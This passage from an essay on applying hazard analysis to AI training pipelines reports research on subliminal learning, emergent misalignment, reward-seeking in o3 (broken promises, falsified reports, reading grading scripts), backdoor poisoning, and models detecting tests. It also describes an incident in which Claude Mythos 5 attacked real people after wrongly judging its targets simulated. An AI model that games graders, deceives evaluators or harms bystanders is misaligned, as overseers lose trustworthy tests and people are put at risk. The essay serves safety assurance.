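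Inspecting the data would not have helped much. The researchers trained a simple classifier to tell a panda-loving teacher's lists from a neutral teacher's, and it scored 0.53, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. More complex abilities can also pass through unrelated data. In *Beyond Owls* (2026), a student's accuracy at counting letters rose from 27.3% to 59.8%.

Researchers disagree about how general the effect is. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) attribute it to low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a form of fine-tuning that saves compute by training a small addition to the model's weights and leaving the originals unchanged. In their tests, the effect was strongest for additions of moderate size and vanished when they trained all the weights. It also depended on the prompt. A student trained on numbers from a wolf-loving teacher mentioned wolves in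 about 50% of its answers when the test used the same opening instructions as the training, and in about 13% when the test used none, compared with about 9% for the untrained model.

*Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026) found the effect after training all the weights of Pythia-160M, a much smaller model, so LoRA is not always necessary. It also found a much weaker effect between unrelated models. When teacher and student started from the same model, 97% of students preferred the animal more strongly than any control did, and the median gain among those students was 35 percentage points. Between two different architectures, 14% did, with a median gain of 2.5 points. Whether the effect survives full training of larger models remains unsettled, but a company that uses LoRA could still be affected even if the effect depends on LoRA in those models.

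Suppose the pharmacy company has an existing chatbot write some of its training data. Before 2025, a careful team could have used the guideword AS WELL AS to ask whether the chatbot's opinions might get into the data. The team would have added a working filter for them and closed the row. It might also have recorded which chatbot wrote each item, since traceability is one of its parameters. That record would have helped a later investigation, but nobody would have had a reason to reject data that passed every check.

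### A tendency that grew during training

During reinforcement learning, a model that tries to satisfy its grader behaves just like one that tries to do what its developers want, as long as the grader rewards the right things. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) calls trying to satisfy the grader "reward-seeking" and measures it by changing what a model believes.

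The researchers, at Apollo Research and OpenAI, generated thousands of invented memos, articles and other documents. In one set, the grader wanted a certain behaviour and OpenAI's leadership wanted the opposite. In the other set, they swapped the preferences. They fine-tuned one copy of the model on each set and compared the copies. If *R*₁ is the rate of the behaviour when the grader wants it and *R*₂ the rate when the leadership wants it, the gap is

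ln(*R*₁/(1 − *R*₁)) − ln(*R*₂/(1 − *R*₂)).

A positive gap means that the model's behaviour leans towards the grader's judgement. The logarithms keep the gap from looking small just because a behaviour is already very common or very rare.

Højmark and colleagues applied this to four saved copies from one run that trained OpenAI's o3 for capability, without safety training. They started with conflicts over harmless coding style choices, such as single or double quotation marks. Copies from later in the run sided more often with the grader against users and leadership. Their choices changed much less in conflicts that did not involve the grader, such as those between users and leadership.

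They then tested honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, but could finish its coding task only by breaking the promise.

| Copy of the model | Promises broken if the grader rewards finishing the task | Promises broken if the grader rewards honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in the run | 40% | 24% | 0.7 |
| Late in the run | 87% | 9% | 4.2 |

A second test, on falsifying reports, showed the same pattern. The method also gave sensible results on a model that Redwood Research had trained to cheat at coding tests. On one coding-style question, that model shifted towards the grader by an average of 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the original model.

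The evidence of growth comes from only one run, and most of the tasks were short. The invented documents may also have changed the model in ways the researchers did not intend. The researchers had to revise the documents many times to get reliable results, so finding no gap in a new model would not show that it lacks the tendency. Still, this is the only one of the four results that comes from a company's actual training run for a major model.

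The guideword AS WELL AS, applied to the reward, comes close to identifying reward-seeking, but it prompts a team to look for bad answers that score well. Reward-seeking doesn't require such answers, because a model that correctly predicts the judgments of a flawless grader gets full marks. The o3 graders may have had flaws, and some copies of the model searched for and read the grading scripts, so ordinary deviations could have contributed to its reward-seeking.

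Before 2026, several researchers had already argued, based on which strategies earn reward, that training would favour reward-seeking, so a well-read team could have written a row for it. The row would have lacked a good check until someone found a way to distinguish reward-seeking models from others.

### Was the intent badly written?

A defender of guideword analysis could argue that the written intents are incomplete. The pharmacy company's intent for supervised tuning covers only the demonstrations, although the company also wants the model to stay otherwise unchanged. If the team adds this to the intent, emergent misalignment counts as a deviation from it.

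This criticism is partly fair. Researchers knew before 2025 that fine-tuning can weaken a model's safeguards, so a team could have written the longer intent. That team would probably have checked whether the tuned model still refused dangerous requests, but many questions that reveal emergent misalignment contain no such request. In one of Schreiber and Goldstein's tests, the model had to complete a sentence about what it would do to someone who had betrayed it. When trained on secure code, DeepSeek-V3.1 wrote that it would end the friendship, but when trained on insecure code, it wrote that it would track the person down with a gun.

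If the team went further and wrote the intent as "produce a model with no hazardous behaviour", any hazardous behaviour would be a deviation by definition. But claiming that the pipeline ran as intended would then mean making a claim about the model's behaviour, and the company would have to test the model to support it, just as it would without a worksheet.

### Does OTHER THAN cover it?

OTHER THAN covers all four results, as a defender can also point out, because each time the model learned something other than what its developers wanted. But a team could write "the model learns something else" for any training run, and without a particular cause, effect or check, they would have nothing to do next.

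In an informal experiment, *Will Any Crap Cause Emergent Misalignment?*, Bostock fine-tuned a version of GPT on harmless but scatological answers, and the resulting model produced harmful outputs. An informal follow-up, *will non dual crap cause emergent misalignment*, reports no such effect from another odd dataset. A team could have written the same OTHER THAN row for both datasets, so the row would not have helped it decide which one to avoid.

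More expertise might not have helped either. *Emergent Misalignment is Easy, Narrow Misalignment is Hard* reports that experts in a pre-registered survey failed to predict emergent misalignment. A typical HAZOP team is unlikely to know more than those experts about how models generalise.

Emergent misalignment is partly predictable by other means. In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) measured the distance between the base model's internal representations of a question and of the training data. The shorter the distance, the more malicious the model's answer tended to be after training. The correlation between distance and maliciousness averaged −0.73 across 12 combinations of model and dataset.

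That figure is somewhat inflated, because the researchers averaged the answers in groups of up to 20 questions and reported the layer with the best correlation. The method also only ranks questions by risk, so someone still has to think of looking for malicious answers. But unlike any guideword, it uses measurements from before training to predict where the problem will be worst.

Li and colleagues also found that presenting the same content as code instead of advice reduced misalignment by about half on average. "Format" is one of the pharmacy company's preprocessing parameters. The team would have checked it for errors, but would not have expected a correct format to affect whether the model suggested crimes.

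The guideword OTHER THAN becomes useful once an analyst knows which specific deviation to list under it. Each of the four results can add a specific row to the next analysis, though sometimes under a different guideword.

| Node | New row | Check |
|---|---|---|
| Collection | NO traceability: nobody knows which model wrote some of the training data | Record the model and its instructions for each item |
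| Supervised tuning | MORE duration: answers on other subjects change while results on the task still look good | Ask each saved copy questions unrelated to medicines |
| Reinforcement learning | OTHER THAN reward: the model learns to satisfy the reward model instead of customers | Change what copies of the model believe about the grader and compare them |
| Evaluation | PART OF content: the tests do not cover situations in which equally good runs differ | Tune with several seeds and compare the models on unusual questions |

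These rows cover effects that the old worksheet missed. The team should mark the effects as "argued" until someone has tested them in this pipeline, since several results varied with the model, seed or tuning method. Only the first check concerns the process, and the other three examine models. None of the rows came from a guideword session, and they don't protect against the next effect of this kind.

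### Three cases

Whether guidewords can help depends on what went wrong.

| Case | Example | Can guidewords reach it? |
|---|---|---|
| A real deviation that nobody looked for | A grader receives the model's private reasoning by mistake | Yes, if the team has a suitable node and parameter |
| An intent that left something out | A test of an eye-disease model omits a camera that clinics use | Sometimes, if the team can compare the intent with the stated use |
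| An intended process with an unforeseen result | Training on unpopular tastes makes a model malicious | No, until someone has discovered the effect |

The method is meant for the first case. If a team misses such a deviation, it can improve its list of nodes and parameters.

In the second case, success depends on having something to compare the intent with. A team could find the gap in the eye-disease test by checking it against a list of the clinics' cameras. No such list exists for a reward, so a team would find an omission there only if someone happened to think of it.

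The experiments with insecure code and bad advice are weak examples of the third case, because their training data were visibly harmful. If a company trained a model on such answers by accident, that would be an ordinary deviation in its data. If it did so on purpose, its intent would be at fault, and anyone who read a sample could tell. The results on unpopular tastes and filtered numbers are much stronger examples, because a reviewer who read the data would have found little reason to stop the run. They are also further from normal practice. Wang and colleagues found that training on human-written data caused broad misalignment only if the tuned model was slightly incoherent or the original model was already slightly misaligned.

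Underspecification belongs partly to the second case and partly to the third. A team using guidewords can find that a test omits a camera, but can't predict how much two correctly trained models will differ on images from that camera. Reward-seeking is harder to place. If faults in the o3 graders encouraged it, a team could have looked for those faults. If it would have grown even with faultless graders, it belongs to the third case. Højmark and colleagues' experiment cannot show which of these is true.

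The boundary between the second and third cases also moves as knowledge improves. In 2024, a company that trained a student model on a teacher model's filtered output could not reasonably have been expected to foresee subliminal learning. A company that does the same in December 2026 without recording which teacher it used has left a known hazard out of its analysis.

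## Adding evidence that links the pipeline to behaviour

A finished worksheet does not give a value for *b*, the chance that a faultless run produces a hazardous model. It also leaves many effects marked "argued" because nobody has tested them. An analyst can narrow both gaps with experiments, tests of the released model and, to a small extent so far, theory. All of these take more work than a guideword session, so it makes sense to start with the rows that matter most.

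Row 12 of the pharmacy company's worksheet is a good candidate for added evidence. In that row, the labelling tool reverses 1,500 of the 30,000 preference pairs. In the worst case, the reversed pairs are all the pairs about blood thinners. The team gave the row a severity of 9 but has never seen the effect.

### Making the mistake on purpose

The most direct way to learn how swapped labels affect a model is to tune one on them. The engineers can make two copies of a smaller model from the same family for internal testing only, tune one with correct labels and the other with swapped labels, and ask both the same questions about blood thinners.

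The effect of swapping labels depends on which labels are swapped. *Stress-Testing ML Pipelines with Adversarial Data Corruption* (Zhu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) describes SAVAGE, a program that searches for the realistic data errors that would harm a pipeline most. An outer search varies what the errors depend on; for example, wages might be missing more often for people without insurance. An inner search then adjusts which records the errors affect and how badly. SAVAGE needs only the pipeline's final score, so it can test cleaning and training together.

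Corrupting about 5% of the data using the patterns SAVAGE found severely reduced performance, far more than random or hand-designed errors did. Patterned errors are also common in practice. Zhu and colleagues examined over 1,100 columns with missing values in 398 public census tables and tried to use the other columns to predict which values were missing. For 91% of the columns, the predictions scored above 0.9, where 1 is perfect.

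Row 12 also concerns 5% of the data, so the company should compare three versions: correct labels, 1,500 pairs swapped at random, and all 1,500 blood-thinner pairs swapped. An engineer who tried only the random version might well conclude that the deviation is harmless. SAVAGE works on tables rather than text, so it is more useful for designing this experiment than for predicting its result.

The engineers also have to decide whether to keep the number of bad examples or their share of the data constant when they shrink the run. Keeping the share constant can mislead. Souly and colleagues reported in 2025 that about 250 poisoned documents were enough to give a language model a backdoor, whether it had 600 million or 13 billion parameters, even though the largest models had trained on more than 20 times as much clean data as the smallest. The attack's success therefore depended on the number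 of poisoned documents rather than their share. That may not carry over to row 12, because clean data rarely contradict a backdoor, which concerns unusual inputs, whereas swapped labels compete with correct labels on related medicines. Running the experiment at two sizes would show whether the number or the share is the better predictor.

Varying how many blood-thinner pairs are wrong would also help show whether the check in row 12 is large enough. That check tests the reward model on 50 extra pairs, a few for each subject. If unsafe answers become common only when most of the blood-thinner labels are wrong, the few pairs on that subject should be enough to detect any swap that matters. But if one wrong label in ten is enough to make unsafe answers common, the reward model could get all of those few pairs right and still do harm, so the company would need a larger check.

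This experiment measures the effect of a deliberately introduced deviation. It therefore provides evidence about *a*, the chance of a hazardous model after a deviation, and only the runs with correct labels provide evidence about *b*.

### Repeating the run

One run of each version is not enough, because two runs on identical data can differ by chance. If swapping the labels had no effect, the swapped run would still do worse about half the time. The chance of every swapped run doing worse than every correctly labelled run would be 1 in 20 with three runs of each version, and 1 in 252 with five.

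*Self-reward can elicit diverse model personas* (Zhong, 2026) gives an extreme example of how far training runs can diverge. In this informal experiment, Qwen3.5-2B, a small chat model, gave itself a reward from 0 to 9 after each answer. Zhong trained it 60 times, 30 with each of two wordings of the request for a reward. All the runs started from the same model and used the same 2,400 prompts in the same order. Some of the resulting models claimed human-like feelings, one wrote strings of hyphenated nonsense, and another learned to declare its own drafts worth full marks. Before training, the model always identified itself as Qwen3.5, made by Alibaba, but afterwards some versions gave other identities, including "the Guardian Angel of China".

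Little constrains training when a model sets its own reward, so runs that use pharmacists' labels should differ from one another much less. The company would have to repeat its own run to find out how much less.

Suppose the engineers tune five models with correct labels, changing only the random seed, and none tends to give dangerous advice about blood thinners. If a share *x* of all such runs would produce that tendency, the chance that none of the five has it is (1 − *x*)^5, which falls to 5% when *x* is about 45%. The company can therefore say with 95% confidence only that fewer than 45% of runs would produce it.

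| Runs, none with the trait | 95% upper bound on the share of runs that would have it |
|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 5 | 45% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 30 | 10% |
| 59 | 5% |
| 299 | 1% |

Hardly anyone can afford 59 full-size runs. Small runs are much cheaper, but the company then has to argue that the full-size model would behave the same way.

These bounds describe the pipeline, so they matter most when the company retrains, because the next model will come from a new run. The company can learn far more about version 1.0 by reading its answers than by tuning four more models. If 40% of runs would have the trait, version 1.0 could still be free of it, but the company would have good reason to look harder for it there. Even if version 1.0 is free of the trait, the company could not assume that version 1.1 will be.

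Engineers who do repeated runs are also tempted to release whichever model scores best. The best of five scores is partly luck, so they need to test the chosen model again on prompts they didn't use to choose it.

### Testing the model that customers will use

If one of the 2,000 evaluation prompts produced a dangerous answer, the 95% upper bound on the released model's failure rate would rise from about 0.15% to about 0.24%.

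The bound for a single subject is much weaker. If 5% of the 2,000 prompts concern blood thinners, only 100 prompts cover them, and no failures in 100 gives a bound of about 3%. The bound also depends on the prompts being independent. If someone produced the 2,000 prompts by rewording 100 questions 20 times each, the test may provide little more evidence than 100 prompts would.

Pai (2025), in *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance*, explains why the choice of inputs matters so much. A model that has stopped learning gives the same response whenever it receives the same input, so its errors are systematic. The chance comes from the inputs. Let Pr(*x*) be the probability that input *x* occurs in use, and let 1(*x*) equal 1 if the model gets *x* wrong and 0 if it gets it right. Then

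probability of failure = Σ 1(*x*) Pr(*x*),

summed over all possible inputs. If a newspaper story prompts thousands of customers to ask about one drug, Pr(*x*) changes, and the failure rate can rise although the model is the same. A chatbot that chooses its words partly at random does not fit Pai's description exactly, so an assessor should ask the most important questions more than once.

Pai also shows how to derive a target from the safety needs of the whole system. In the example, a system uses a camera and a neural network to detect "No Entry" signs while an aircraft taxis, and warns the crew. The pilots are also watching, so losing the warning counts as a minor failure, with a limit of one in 1,000 flight hours. Working back from that limit gives a limit for the network of two failures in 10,000 flights. Supporting that figure would take about 15,000 independent trials without a failure.

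Aviation authorities judge conventional software only by how it was developed, but Pai expects them to also require a limit on failures for machine learning. A company that presented just a pipeline analysis would then meet half of the requirement.

### When the model suspects a test

The failure bound also assumes that the model treats an assessor's question like a customer's. Evaluation awareness, a model's ability to recognise a test, makes this assumption doubtful. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) describes recent results from Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body that tests models before their release. In one test, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96% of episodes whether it was being evaluated, according to 凤凰网科技's Chinese news report *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026). Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that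 the evaluator was reading its thoughts.

If the pharmacy company's model suspected a test just as often, only about 80 of the 2,000 prompts would show how it answers when it doesn't suspect one. With no failures in those 80, the upper bound on the failure rate would be 3.7% instead of 0.15%. Even 3.7% could be too low, because a model may suspect a test without writing that down.

The calculation is probably too pessimistic for a pharmacy. Safety tests often put a model in a contrived situation, whereas a question about ibuprofen looks the same whoever sends it. A model can also consider that it might be in a test without changing its answer.

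Anthropic's audit of Mythos 5.2 tried to separate noticing a test from acting on it. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that 43% of the transcripts scored at least 6 out of 10 for evaluation awareness, up from 36% for Claude Opus 5.5. A score of 6 means that readings from inside the model connected its awareness to a concrete choice. But cheema points out that Anthropic gave little or no estimate of the direction or size of the awareness's effect on the model's behaviour.

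A model may behave worse during a test if it thinks nothing is real. In July 2026, during an AISI cybersecurity evaluation, Claude Mythos 5 attempted a supply-chain attack, which reaches victims through software they rely on, against real people who had nothing to do with the task. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour in UK AISI's July 2026 Security Incident*, recreated the evaluation in simulation. The model frequently reasoned, with invalid justifications, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that attacking would harm real people. The investigators advise evaluators to treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation.

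The pharmacy company can reduce the problem by taking its test prompts from real customers' questions and sending them in the same format as live traffic. It can also send each question twice, with and without a cue that suggests a test, and compare the answers. If the cue makes no difference, suspicion probably matters less, although the model may have suspected a test both times. Regularly reviewing real answers after release avoids the problem almost entirely, but any dangerous answer will already have reached a customer.

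### Joining the evidence to a safety requirement

These tests don't settle which failures count or how rare they must be. AMLAS, a method from the University of York, starts with those questions. *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) divides the work into six stages. Each stage ends with an argument pattern, a reusable outline of claims that developers fill in with their own evidence.

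The pattern's top claim is that the machine-learning component satisfies the safety requirements allocated to it in a defined environment. This claim rests on the explicit assumption that somebody has worked out the right requirements for the whole system, and the evidence for that assumption belongs in that system's safety case. The argument then divides into two parts, one about developing the component and one about deploying it.

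In an example about self-driving cars, the component must identify pedestrians on or near a crossing, and locate them correctly, when the car is 50 metres away. The requirement does not mention neural networks, because at this stage it should apply whatever technology is used. A similar requirement for the pharmacy might be that when a customer who takes a blood thinner asks about a medicine that increases the risk of bleeding, the service advises against it or refers the customer to a pharmacist.

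Developers then turn this into a measurable requirement on the model, taking account of the rest of the system. Suppose the company will accept dangerous advice in at most one in 10,000 such conversations. If a conventional program checks the names of medicines against a list of interactions and catches nine in ten of the model's mistakes, the model can be allowed to give dangerous advice in up to one in 1,000. This holds only if the program catches that share of the mistakes the model actually makes, and it could catch fewer if the same problem, such as a misspelt name, causes both to fail.

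The table shows how evidence for row 12 would fit into the six stages.

| AMLAS stage | What the claim is mainly about | Evidence for row 12 |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Scoping | The service and its use | The requirement about blood thinners |
| 2. Safety requirements | The written intent | Pharmacists' review of the limit of one in 1,000 |
| 3. Data management | The process | Records of labels; 50 pairs made outside the tool |
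| 4. Model learning | The process and the candidate models | Training log; results from five seeds |
| 5. Model verification | The released model | New questions about blood thinners |
| 6. Deployment | The released model within the service | Checksum; a test with the interaction list switched on |

A pipeline worksheet supplies evidence for the third stage and part of the fourth. If a company had extensive evidence for those stages and none for the fifth, the gap in its argument would be obvious. That gap is harder to see in a worksheet where every row is marked "closed". Failures in verification may also lead the developers to reconsider the requirement itself.

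AMLAS fits language models imperfectly. Hawkins and colleagues wrote it mainly for supervised learning from a fixed dataset, especially classification, and say that its advice, particularly on requirements and data, may also help with reinforcement learning. A reward model is hard to place within AMLAS because it is a product of one round of training and part of the specification for the next.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) combines similar kinds of evidence for large language models. It argues that unknown severe misalignment that shows up everywhere is "very unlikely" in the models it covers, and supports this with four claims. Experience with earlier models and an alignment assessment of the current ones each make such misalignment "unlikely", while two claims about training processes each make it only "somewhat unlikely". Giving process evidence less weight seems right. However, the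 overall conclusion is stronger than any of the four claims, and this is justified only if they would not all be wrong for the same reason. Evaluation awareness, which Anthropic lists as a limitation, could weaken the evidence from both earlier and current models.

### Predicting traits from training conditions

All the evidence so far comes from already-trained models. Researchers are now trying to develop a theory that would predict the results of reinforcement learning before training starts, as chemistry does for a refinery's processes before they are run.

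*Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) borrows the Price equation from evolutionary biology, where it describes how the average value of a trait changes from one generation to the next. In reinforcement learning, answers take the place of organisms and reward takes the place of offspring. Let *z* be 1 if an answer leaves out a warning and 0 if it doesn't, and let *w* be the answer's reward. If training simply made each kind of answer more common in proportion to its reward, the change in the average of *z* would be

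Δ*z̄* = Cov(*w*, *z*) / *w̄*,

where Cov is the covariance, which is positive when the two quantities tend to rise together, and *w̄* is the average reward.

Suppose half of the answers leave out a warning and earn 0.6 on average, while the rest earn 0.5. The covariance is 0.025 and the average reward is 0.55, so the share of answers without a warning rises from 50% to about 54.5%. After ten such rounds it is 86%. The omission may spread only because the reward model gives higher scores to fluent answers, which happen to contain fewer warnings. Real training also changes a model in ways that selection alone does not explain, so the full equation has a second term for those changes.

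When the researchers trained a simple table of probabilities, traits that correlated with the reward became more common and traits that correlated negatively became rarer. The Price equation also tracked changes in small language models, where the initial correlation was a guide to the direction of the change but not a reliable guide to its size.

This suggests a simple check for the pharmacy company. Before reinforcement learning, engineers could generate a few hundred answers about blood thinners and have the reward model score them while a pharmacist marks the dangerous ones. If the dangerous answers score higher on average, training will probably make them more common. The check could reveal the swapped labels in row 12, the hurried labelling in row 5 or a cause that nobody had listed, because it tests the reward scores regardless of what made them wrong.

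Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (van der Weij and colleagues, 3 December 2026) introduces Trait Selection Decomposition, a mathematical framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common. The framework predicts that, for a fixed amount of computing, more varied training favours strategies that work in many settings, such as reward-seeking. *Physics of RL* reaches a similar hypothesis with a toy model, in which varied enough training lets reward-seeking take over even if it starts out very rare.

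Such findings may not transfer from one pipeline to another. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) repeated the reward-seeking experiment that Højmark and colleagues had run on o3, this time using public copies of Olmo 3 from before and after reinforcement learning. The effect did not appear. Olmo may lack the tendency, or the test may have been too weak to find it. Either way, the pharmacy company could not copy the o3 result into its worksheet as a measured effect.

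A more basic limit of the pharmacist's check is that someone has to name a trait before calculating its correlation with the reward. An analyst can use the theory to ask whether missing warnings will spread, but only after thinking of missing warnings.

### The claim for row 12

Suppose the company carries out this work and the results are good. Its safety case could then include the following invented statement.

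> On a smaller model, reversing all 1,500 labels about blood thinners raised the share of dangerous answers on that subject from 1% to 22%, averaged over five runs of each kind. Reversing 1,500 labels at random had no measurable effect. In the run that produced version 1.0, the 50 pairs made outside the labelling tool showed no reversal. We ran the full pipeline five times, and none of the resulting models had a raised rate of dangerous answers about blood thinners, so we are 95% confident that fewer than 45% of such runs would produce a model that did. Version 1.0 gave no dangerous answers to 3,000 new questions drawn at random from those that customers taking blood thinners asked in May, so we are 95% confident that fewer than 0.1% of such questions would receive one. It also gave none when we added a cue that suggested a test, but we do not know whether the model detected a test when there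 was no cue.

The first paragraph is about the pipeline and the second is about version 1.0. If the company retrains the model, it can reuse most of the first paragraph but has to gather new evidence for the second. The evidence from version 1.0 would also still be valid if the labels had been wrong in a way that the 50 pairs missed, because it does not depend on how the model became safe.

This work covers one row and one subject. It took 15 small runs, five full runs and 200 hours of pharmacists' time to mark 6,000 answers at two minutes each. The company cannot do that for 130 rows, but it could do it for the few that have a severity of 9 or 10 and an effect supported only by argument so far. It could rely on the general evaluation for the rest.
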